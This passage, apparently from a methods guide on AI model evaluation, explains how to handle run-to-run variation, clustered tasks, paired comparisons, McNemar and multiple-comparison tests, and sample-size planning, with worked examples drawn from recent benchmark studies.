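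Identical settings still give different answers because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group and schedule the work. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. For DeepSWE-preview, the typical pair of runs first differed at the 5th token (a word or part of one) at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. Two runs of another model at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. The model then searched a specific file in one run and failed the task, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved it.

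*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, incidentally provides similar evidence. It compared agents with and without a simulated user who gives feedback, but the user stepped in only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts with and without the user were therefore repeat runs under identical conditions, all at temperature zero. With one model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail, and with another, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did.

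### Measured variation between runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how consistently agents pass or fail the same task. At Princeton, they ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times per task on two suites: 165 tasks from GAIA, which call for web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the study, with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. They score each task as follows and average over tasks:

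outcome consistency = (2 × share of runs passed − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 minus the rescaled within-task variance, so a lower score means a team has more to gain from repeated runs. A task that always ends the same way scores 1, one that passes half the time scores 0, and one that passes four times in five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. With only five runs, the score somewhat overstates consistency, since a task with a true pass rate of one half scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. The calculation is also easy to get wrong, and four readers found a mistake in how an earlier version of the published paper stated it.

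The Princeton comment to NIST explains why this matters to users. Two models can both score 70%, but one may fail the same 30% of tasks every time while the other fails different tasks on each attempt. Users can learn which tasks to avoid with the first model, but they cannot predict which tasks the second will fail. A single run is not enough to distinguish the two models. Both have a total variance of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3), which is entirely between tasks for the first model and entirely within tasks for the second.

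In small suites, the choice of tasks can cause more error than variation between runs. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) turned a detective board game into a test with 37 questions, scored from 0 to 3, and ran GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 five times each. The standard deviation between runs was 0.08, while the standard error from the limited number of questions was 0.15. They combined the two into a total of 0.17, which probably counts some of the run variation twice, since scores on individual questions already include this variation, but the difference is small.

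They also compared the models with people, which added another source of error because only five people had played. GPT-4.1 scored at the 53rd percentile of human players. Variation between runs alone gave a 95% interval from the 45th to the 61st percentile, the choice of questions gave the 34th to the 71st, and the small number of human players alone gave the 1st to the 82nd. More runs of the model would therefore have done very little to reduce the uncertainty in this comparison.

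On a larger suite, the two sources of variance can be about equal. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in their second scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run of 500 tasks at that score. About half of that variance therefore comes from chance differences between runs on the same tasks, and averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error only to about 1.6 points.

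Their repeated runs also show how much a second chance is worth. If the model passed a task in c of m runs, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen runs passed is:

1 − (ways to choose k runs from the m − c failures) ÷ (ways to choose k runs from all m)

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. For the same model and scaffold, pass@5 was 52.9%, but the model passed all five attempts on only 15.5% of tasks. A report that gives only the average pass rate of 34.4% does not show this range.

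Two smaller studies tested newer models. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran current Anthropic and OpenAI models three times each on 32 web applications. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on operations-research problems such as planning and scheduling. The table lists both studies with the others.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Runs | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview, Devstral-2 | 500 software issues | 10 per set-up | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points; best and worst runs 2.2 to 6.0 points apart |
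| Leelawat and Griffin | GPT-5, GPT-4.1 | 37 detective questions | 5 | Standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 3 |
| *EvoWeb* | Anthropic and GPT-5.6 models | 32 web applications | 3 | Standard deviation of the grade from 0.004 (Fable 5) to about 0.025 (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8) |
| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Operations-research problems | 3 | Standard deviation of up to 6.5 points, for the pass rate on easy tasks |
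| *WatchPoint* | M2.7, GLM-5 | 980 and 820 web-development tasks | 2 | 11.5% and 12.7% of tasks changed result |

The figures based on three runs are very rough. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the one measured from three runs, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 times for ten. *EvoWeb* acknowledges this problem and sensibly treats a gap of 0.001 between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 as noise. *ORAgentBench* included one of its three runs because that run was closest to the results in its main table, which may well make the spread look smaller than it is.

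*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) goes to the other extreme, with 52 runs of each pairing on a single coding task. That many runs can give a precise estimate of the variation within that task, but one task gives no information about variation between tasks.

### Differences in computing set-up

Repeated runs average out chance variation only if it varies independently from run to run. An agent's computing environment limits its memory and time, and these limits are the same for every run. If they lower the score, a thousand runs will give a very precise estimate of the lowered score.

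Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

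Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut the share of tasks that crashed from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score stayed within the noise because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut crashes by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now use methods that needed more memory. Tight and generous limits therefore test somewhat different skills. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages. Under a tight limit they run out of memory before they start writing a solution, while a model that writes the calculation from scratch can still succeed.

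In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic reports no significance test for this smaller gain. It also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this. Running a test on several days would help average out such effects. The remedy for memory limits is instead to fix them at a sensible level and publish them. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0 and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

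Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. That is a reasonable rule of thumb for coding agents, though the right threshold will depend on how much memory and time the tasks need.

### Clusters and effective sample size

Related tasks cause the same problem as pooled runs. Suppose a cluster has m tasks, each score has variance v, and any two scores in the cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of the cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's average:

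(v ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Without correlation it would be v ÷ m, so the bracket shows how much the correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the number of tasks by the same bracket gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a suite has 40 tasks in 8 clusters of 5, with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 40 tasks give about as much information as 13 independent ones. At a score of 60%, the usual formula gives a margin of 15 points on either side. Using 13.3 tasks instead of 40 increases the margin to 26 points.

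Writing more tasks for the same clusters would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.5, eight clusters can never provide more information than 16 independent tasks, however many tasks each cluster contains. Doubling the number of clusters would double the effective sample size to about 27.

A team seldom knows the correlation in advance. The clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that Miller recommends, estimates its effect from the scores themselves:

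clustered standard error = √(usual standard error² + (sum over pairs) ÷ n²)

For each task, the team subtracts the overall mean from its score, then multiplies the result by the same difference for every other task in its cluster. The team adds up these products, counting each pair twice, and puts the sum into the formula. A pair of tasks increases the standard error if both scores are above the mean or both are below it. If scores in a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the result is close to the usual standard error. If scores in a cluster are always identical, each cluster counts as a single task.

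Suppose the eight clusters have five tasks each, and the model passes 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 0 of them, or 24 out of 40. The usual standard error is 7.8 points and the clustered one is 13.7, almost the same as in the calculation with a correlation of 0.5. If the team has run each task several times, it should first average the runs for each task and then apply the formula to those averages.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

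| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has by far the most questions, but they are equivalent to far fewer independent questions than RACE-H's. DROP's clusters are larger, with about 16 questions each compared with 3 in RACE-H, and the ratio implies a stronger correlation within them (roughly 0.5 compared with 0.1). A team therefore has to calculate a correction factor for its own test instead of using one from another test.

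Clusters are easy to overlook when nobody designed the suite around them. The 37 questions in *Watson & Holmes* come from 11 detective stories, and a model that misunderstands a story may well miss all its questions. Leelawat and Griffin calculated a standard error of 0.15 as if the questions were unrelated. If the correlation between questions from the same story were 0.3, which is only a guess, the standard error would be about 0.19. Random variation between runs can also affect related tasks together. The 980 tasks in *WatchPoint* belong to 50 projects, and in one project the pass rate fell from 30% to zero between identical runs. So many changes in the same direction would be unusual if each task varied separately, and a single early error may have ruined several tasks.

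### Suites with few clusters

The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters, because it depends on how much the clusters differ from each other. If a model passes three of the five tasks in each of two clusters, the usual standard error is 16 points. The clustered one is only 5 because the two clusters have the same pass rate, which can easily happen by chance.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated suites with 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of five tasks each. On the smaller suites, both the clustered interval and the methods that ignored the clusters fell short of their nominal coverage. Replacing 1.96 with Student's t multiplier, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are clusters, partly corrects this. With eight clusters the multiplier is 2.36, which widens the margin in the example above from 27 points to 32.

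Their own solution is Bayesian. It assumes that the model has an overall accuracy, that each cluster has an accuracy of its own scattered around the overall one, and that a further number controls how widely the clusters scatter. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw many thousands of pairs from the prior, each with an overall accuracy and an amount of scatter.
2. For each pair, calculate how likely it would be to produce the number of passes observed in each cluster.
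3. Draw again from these pairs, with repeats, so that the likelier ones appear more often.
4. Take the middle 95% of the overall accuracies as the interval.

This method accounts for how little we can learn about the scatter from a few clusters, and its coverage in the simulations was much better. But the simulations favored it, because their data came from exactly the model and prior it assumes. The simulated correlations were also strong, averaging about 0.6, which is higher than Miller's ratios imply for any of his three tests. The clustered standard error should do less badly when correlations are weaker.

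Even so, the Bayesian interval is the better choice for a suite with few clusters, and mixed models extend the same idea to more complicated data. With hundreds of clusters, as in Miller's examples, the clustered standard error is adequate and simpler. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which would let readers see that a suite of 40 tasks has only eight clusters.

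## Comparing two or more models on the same tasks

Evaluation teams often need to know whether a new model beats the old one, or whether a changed prompt helped. Both questions are about the difference between two scores, and that difference has its own standard error.

### Unpaired and paired standard errors

If the two models attempted different tasks, their errors are unrelated and the variances add up:

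unpaired standard error = √(standard error of A² + standard error of B²)

If they attempted the same tasks, the team can make a paired comparison. It subtracts B's score from A's on each task and treats the results as a single list of scores:

paired standard error = (standard deviation of the task differences) ÷ √(number of tasks)

Both methods give the same estimate of the difference, but the paired standard error is usually smaller. A suite that happens to contain many hard tasks lowers both models' scores, and the subtraction cancels most of that bad luck. Miller gives a formula that shows how much this helps:

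paired standard error² = A² + B² − 2 × correlation × A × B

Here A and B are the two models' standard errors, and the correlation measures how much the models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Pairing does not reduce the variance if the correlation is zero, and halves it if the correlation is 0.5 and the standard errors are equal. (Miller gives the reduction as a third in an example of this kind, but his formula gives a half.) Bowyer and colleagues point out that a negative correlation could make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one. That should be rare, since the same tasks tend to be hard for different language models.

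Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks, with these invented results:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| A fails | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Model A leads Model B by 10 points on 100 tasks. The standard errors of their separate scores are 4.6 and 4.9 points. An unpaired analysis combines these into a standard error of 6.7 points for the lead, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +23 and includes zero. A paired analysis uses the difference in score on each task, which is +1 on 15 tasks, −1 on 5 and 0 on 80. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the standard error of the lead is 4.4 points and the 95% interval runs from about +1 to +19, which excludes zero.

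Pairing removes the effect of shared task difficulty but not the randomness in each model's answers, because that randomness is independent between models. Repeated runs reduce it, so pairing and repeated runs work best together. Wang estimates how large a lead on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 tasks, must be for its 95% interval to exclude zero. For two models that each pass about half the tasks, the estimate is 11 points without pairing or repeated runs, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both.

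Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The unpaired analysis showed no clear difference. In the paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. After Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), the difference was 3.5 standard errors from zero.

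If the tasks come in clusters, the team should calculate a clustered standard error from the task differences.

### The exact McNemar test

When every task is pass or fail, a team can also use a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It starts from the assumption that the two models are equally good and asks how surprising the results would then be. For the 100 tasks above, the steps are:

1. Count the tasks that only A passed (15) and the tasks that only B passed (5).
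2. Set aside the 80 tasks on which the models agree, since they contain no information about which is better.
3. Treat each of the 20 disagreements as a coin toss, because equally good models would be equally likely to win each one.
4. Calculate the chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses, which is 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576, or 2.07%.
5. Double it, because an equally lopsided result in B's favour would have been just as surprising.

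The answer, 0.041, is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the models were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. SciPy does the calculation in one line of code, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses it to compare its model with Llama 3.1.

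Teams should not put much weight on whether a p-value falls below 0.05, because a single task can move it across that threshold. If B had passed one of the 15 tasks that only A passed, the p-value would have been 0.064. A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a lead. Twenty disagreements split 15 to 5 give a p-value of 0.041 whether the suite has 100 tasks or 10,000, but A's lead would be 10 percentage points in the smaller suite and 0.1 in the larger. A team should therefore report the paired interval as well.

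The test cannot reach significance with fewer than six disagreements. Five that all favour the same model give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. On a suite of 20 tasks, two similar models may well disagree fewer than six times.

Teams use several variants. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation based on the chi-square distribution, which would give 0.044 in this example. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), which studies a way for models to communicate without text, tests only whether its own method is better, so it skips the doubling, which would give 0.021 here. Skipping the doubling is fair only if the team decided on it before seeing the results.

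*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing evaluations, which includes a sign-flip test for partial-credit scores or scores averaged over runs. The program takes the difference between two models' scores on each task, randomly reverses the sign of each difference, and averages the results. It repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the actual average difference. With pass-or-fail scores, this is a form of the McNemar test.

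On small suites, exact tests are safer than the usual paired interval. The exact McNemar test produces false positives at most 5% of the time at any suite size, provided the tasks are independent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons on 3 to 100 tasks and found that on the smaller suites every non-Bayesian interval they tried had coverage well below its nominal level. They recommend a Bayesian paired interval instead. Their simulation drew the correlation between models evenly from −1 to 1, so in half the cases the models tended to fail different tasks, and the shortfall could be different for real models.

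### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

Two models can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, though readers often compare models by checking for overlap. In the example of 100 tasks, A's interval runs from 61% to 79% and B's from 50% to 70%. The intervals overlap by almost 9 points, but the paired interval and the McNemar test both show a significant difference.

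Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test even without pairing. If the models have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors, whereas the unpaired interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 1.96 × √2 = 2.77. Requiring the intervals to separate is therefore equivalent to requiring a p-value below about 0.006. For a single comparison, if the usual 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, because the standard error of the difference can never exceed the sum of the two models' standard errors.

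*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) shows the problem in practice. It trained a small model to find flaws in research papers and compared it with five much larger models on 100 papers. Each model's F1 score combines the share of its criticisms that were sound and important with the share of known flaws it found. The table shows the two closest rivals.

| Model | F1 | Separate 95% interval | PaperCritic's lead | Paired 95% interval |
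|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic-4B | 45.14 | 39.20 to 50.81 | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 39.32 | 33.56 to 44.82 | 5.82 | −0.75 to 12.62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.10 | 34.10 to 44.07 | 6.03 | 0.32 to 11.82 |

The separate intervals for PaperCritic and Claude Opus 5 overlap between 39.20 and 44.07, but the paired interval for their 6.03-point difference excludes zero. Ryu and colleagues calculated the paired interval with a bootstrap that scored every model on the same random draws of papers. Judging from the widths of the separate intervals, an unpaired analysis would have given an interval of roughly −1.6 to 13.7.

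Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek scored within 0.2 points of each other, so these results don't justify concluding that PaperCritic beats Claude Opus 5 but only ties with DeepSeek. Their paired intervals against PaperCritic differ mainly because DeepSeek's scores on individual papers followed PaperCritic's less closely. The intervals also don't account for the choice of judge. The scores in the table come from GPT-5.4, and when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge, PaperCritic's lead over Claude Opus 5 grew to 11.3 points.

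### Galleon and Dreadnought

Miller's main example compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks. A company wants the better one for coding and mathematics.

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
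| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought leads Galleon on two of the three benchmarks, and by wider margins than Galleon leads on the third, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. HumanEval has too few questions to resolve a 3-point gap. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they fall into only 250 clusters, so Miller uses a clustered standard error of 1.7 points. Without clustering, the standard error would be about 1.0 and Dreadnought's lead on MGSM would look significant.

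Miller's paper gives Dreadnought's HumanEval score as both 87.7% and 86.7%, but only 86.7% fits the stated difference. His confidence interval for the HumanEval difference also looks too narrow. The separate standard errors (3.2 and 3.0 points) and the correlation (0.64) imply a paired standard error of about 2.6 points instead of his 2.1, which widens the interval to about −8.3 to +2.1 but doesn't change the conclusion.

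Miller says a careful analyst would tend towards the opposite of the first impression that Dreadnought is better overall. The analyst would be right to drop that verdict, but not to choose Galleon instead. If the three benchmarks count equally, Dreadnought leads by an average of 1.1 points, with an interval from about a 3.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.0-point lead for Galleon. The company has good evidence that Galleon is better at the kind of problem in MATH, but little evidence about which model is better at coding.

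### Many comparisons at once

A 5% false-positive rate applies to a single comparison. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two of the differences (45 × 0.05) would still be significant on average. The chance of at least one false positive would be roughly 60%. It would be 90% if the 45 tests were independent, but they aren't, because a model that scores high by chance tends to beat several others at once.

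The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. The Holm correction (1979) misses fewer real differences, and both keep the chance of one or more false positives to at most 5%. To apply Holm to m comparisons, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, with the largest multiplied by 1. The team then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match, and caps every value at 1.

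*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared how well systems could tell from a patient's description which kind of doctor was needed. The study used the McNemar test to compare four pairs of systems on 546 descriptions.

| Pair | Only first correct / only second correct | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM and Bi-LSTM | 51 / 22 | 0.0010 | 4 | 0.004 |
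| Gemini and Grok | 17 / 6 | 0.0347 | 3 | 0.104 |
| XLM-RoBERTa and Grok | 28 / 39 | 0.2218 | 2 | 0.444 |
| SVM and XLM-RoBERTa | 31 / 38 | 0.4701 | 1 | 0.470 |

Gemini's lead over Grok is significant on its own but not after the correction. The PaperCritic result has the same weakness. Ryu and colleagues state that they did not adjust their intervals for multiple comparisons. The interval for Claude Opus 5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, and a Holm correction over the five rivals would double it to about 0.08.

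The result of a correction for multiple comparisons depends on which comparisons the team counts. A team that looks at ten scores and then tests only the largest gap has in effect made all 45 comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore fixes the set before looking at any p-values, either as neighbouring ranks only (9 comparisons for ten models) or as all pairs. Teams can still choose whether to correct all their comparisons together or in separate groups. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two automatic graders with language models, 27 times each, and corrects each set of 27 separately. One correction over all 54 would have been stricter, but even with the separate corrections, only four of the first grader's 27 differences remained significant.

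Correcting strictly for 40 comparisons can roughly double the number of tasks needed to detect the same gap. The Benjamini-Hochberg method (1995) is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, rather than guarding against even one. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) applied it to all 36 pairs of nine models, using about 160 accounting tasks, and 34 differences remained significant. The other two were between models adjacent in the ranking, such as Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 1.2 points apart. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a large table that readers will scan for patterns. Holm is the better choice for a single claim with serious consequences, such as that a new model is safer than the old one.

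Corrected comparisons also help teams avoid ranking models on differences that may be due to chance. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by how fast their code runs, applies the Holm correction to 78 pairs and lists as tied leaders all models that no other model significantly beats. A long list of tied leaders may only mean that the suite was too small to detect differences between them. On one metric in *CADEngBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, none of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly after correction. The study rightly treats this as a lack of evidence for a difference, not as proof that the models are equal.

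### Choosing the best of several candidates

Correction adjusts p-values, but it does nothing about the winner's own score. When a team tries several prompts and reports the best result, the winner has usually been lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it applies equally to a developer that tests many checkpoints and publishes the highest score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected overstatement with K candidates, here in words:

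overstatement = (share of the variance between measured scores that is noise) × (their standard deviation) × (average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution)

Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a team tests each of them on the same 100 tasks. If the correlation between any two prompts' results is 0.5, noise alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about 75% on average, 5 points too high.

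Reporting only the best variant also distorts comparisons between developers. In simulations for *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), reporting the best of 3 variants inflated the score by 1.5 points, and reporting the best of 50 inflated it by 4.0. A developer that tried 50 variants would therefore appear 2.5 points better than an equally good rival that tried 3. The remedy is to score the chosen prompt on held-back tasks, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains.

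Leaderboards select winners in the same way. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew about 270 tasks from the suite's 500, with replacement, and ranked the entries on each draw. They then averaged how far each draw's winner exceeded its own score on the full suite, and scaled that average down to account for the smaller number of tasks. By this estimate, the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. The data are insufficient to rank the thirteen entries in the leading group.

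To check their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top entry's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. The effect is larger here than on a full benchmark because scores from half the tasks are noisier.

They also report that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and that 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Such small gains are a reason for caution, but they do not show that the seven records were luck, because the previous leader's score was inflated too and much of the inflation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired test between the new leader and the old one would directly check whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

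### What pairing requires

A paired comparison requires the results on each task, not just the two average scores. If model A scores 70% and model B scores 60% on the same 100 tasks, their results might differ on 10 tasks, with A correct on all 10, or on 70 tasks, with A correct on 40 and B on the other 30. The McNemar p-value is 0.002 in the first case and about 0.28 in the second.

A team therefore has to keep the result of every run on every task. The table that Chandrahas's library reads is a good minimum. It lists the task identifier, model, score and, for repeated runs, the run number. *Latent Cache Flow* matches its result files by subject, question number and correct answer, so a question whose answer key had changed between two runs would not match. The team also needs to record the version of each task and the settings, including the prompt, tools, time and memory limits, and grader.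 If these differ between the models, pairing will give a precise estimate, but one that mixes their effects with the difference between the models.

Missing results can also bias a comparison. *APEX-Accounting* compares each pair of models only on tasks that both completed, which left 156 to 160 tasks per pair. Dropping so few tasks makes little difference, but if one model had crashed on many of the hardest tasks, dropping them would have made that model look better than it is.

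When evaluators publish results for each task, outsiders can do the same analysis. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* released the raw scores of all 19 models on every item. Xu and colleagues could analyse 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified without running any of them, because the benchmark's maintainers publish the result for each task.

If only average scores are published, an outsider can still calculate the unpaired standard error from those scores and the number of tasks. For small test suites, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many pairs of accuracies from the two models' Beta posteriors and subtracting one from the other. For scores of 70 and 60 out of 100, this gives a probability of about 93% that the higher-scoring model is better.

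Wang suggests estimating the paired standard error of the difference from the ordinary standard error of one model's score when no paired analysis is available. The two were usually close across more than 100,000 pairs of models. They are also close in the example of 100 tasks, at 4.4 and 4.6 points, and for PaperCritic and Claude Opus 5, where both are about 3 points. The estimate is less reliable for two versions of the same model, whose results may be much more alike.

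Comparing models by their average scores, without pairing their results on each question, can change which gaps count as significant. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, using only the averages in Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3. After a Holm correction over all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. Each of the three had a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03 and would have been significant if tested alone. Chandrahas acknowledges that a paired analysis could leave fewer gaps in doubt. If Wang's rule holds for these models, pairing would lower those p-values to about 0.002 or less, and all three gaps would be significant even after the correction.

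Meta's table of published averages also does not show whether all nine scores came from the same test set-up, and better statistics cannot fix that. On a suite as large as 14,042 questions, a difference in prompts or grading could easily affect the scores more than chance does.

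## Planning how many tasks and runs are needed

A developer has updated a model, and its evaluation team must determine whether the new version is better at fixing faulty programs. If it is, the developer will spend another month on safety tests before release. The team plans to run both versions on the same tasks and look for a statistically significant difference.

The test can give a false positive, showing a significant improvement when the update changed nothing, in which case the developer wastes a month. It can also miss a real improvement, which is a false negative, and the model is then released without the extra tests. The significance threshold sets the false-positive rate, usually at 5%. The false-negative rate also depends on how much the model improved, because small improvements are easier to miss.

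Power is the probability that a planned test detects a difference of a stated size, if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting a 20% chance of a false negative. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference the test would detect with the chosen power.

The comparison on 100 tasks in the previous section had too little power, even though its result was significant. Suppose one model truly leads by 10 points, because it alone passes 15% of tasks and the other alone passes 5%. With 100 tasks, the exact McNemar test would reach significance in only about 54% of such comparisons, so a team that found no significant difference would have learned very little.

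### The sample-size formula

Miller gives a formula for a paired comparison of models A and B on independent tasks:

number of tasks = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²(A) ÷ K(A) + σ²(B) ÷ K(B)) ÷ δ²

- δ is the difference the team wants to be able to detect. It should be the smallest one that would change the decision.
- z₁ comes from the false-positive rate and is 1.96 for 5%. z₂ comes from the power and is 0.84 for 80%.
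- ω² is the variance, from task to task, of the true difference between the models. It is zero if A is better by the same amount on every task, and large if the models are good at different tasks.
- σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the within-task variances, which measure the luck in each model's answers.
- K(A) and K(B) are the numbers of runs per task.

The bracket divided by the number of tasks is the squared standard error of the difference. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the result would fall below that threshold half the time by chance. For the result to reach the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.80 standard errors, and solving for the number of tasks gives the formula. Halving δ quadruples the required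 number of tasks.

In Miller's first example, the team wants to detect 3 points with 80% power. He sets ω² to 1/9 and both within-task variances to zero, as if the team scored the probability of the correct answer directly:

2.80² × (1/9) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 969 tasks

He concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. That is too optimistic for agents and for models that reason before answering, because their answers do vary from run to run. The team would need about 1,260 tasks with ten runs each, or 3,876 with one, if the within-task variances were 1/6, as in his second example. The 1/9, however, contains the arithmetic slip noted in the previous section, and the correct value, 1/12, lowers 969 to 727.

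In his second example, which has 198 tasks, going from one run per task to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5 (the formula gives 13.3 and 7.6). The table applies the same assumptions to other suite sizes. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) lists the sizes of several current agent tests, including the airline part of τ²-Bench (50 tasks), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89) and SWE-bench Verified (500).

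| Tasks | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs | One run, typical measured variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 points | 15 | 13 | 20 |
| 89 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| 198 | 13 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 500 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The last column is included because Miller's assumptions are pessimistic for a single run. They imply that the two models get different results on 44% of tasks, whereas Wang's rule of thumb from the previous section implies about 25% when the models pass half the tasks. Even so, a 50-task suite with one run each can reliably detect only very large differences.

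The usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power make sense when a false positive is the worse error. For the developer in this example, missing a real improvement is probably worse than wasting a month. The team could accept a 20% false-positive rate to get 95% power, which would require only 9% more tasks than the usual settings. It has to choose these rates before it sees any results.

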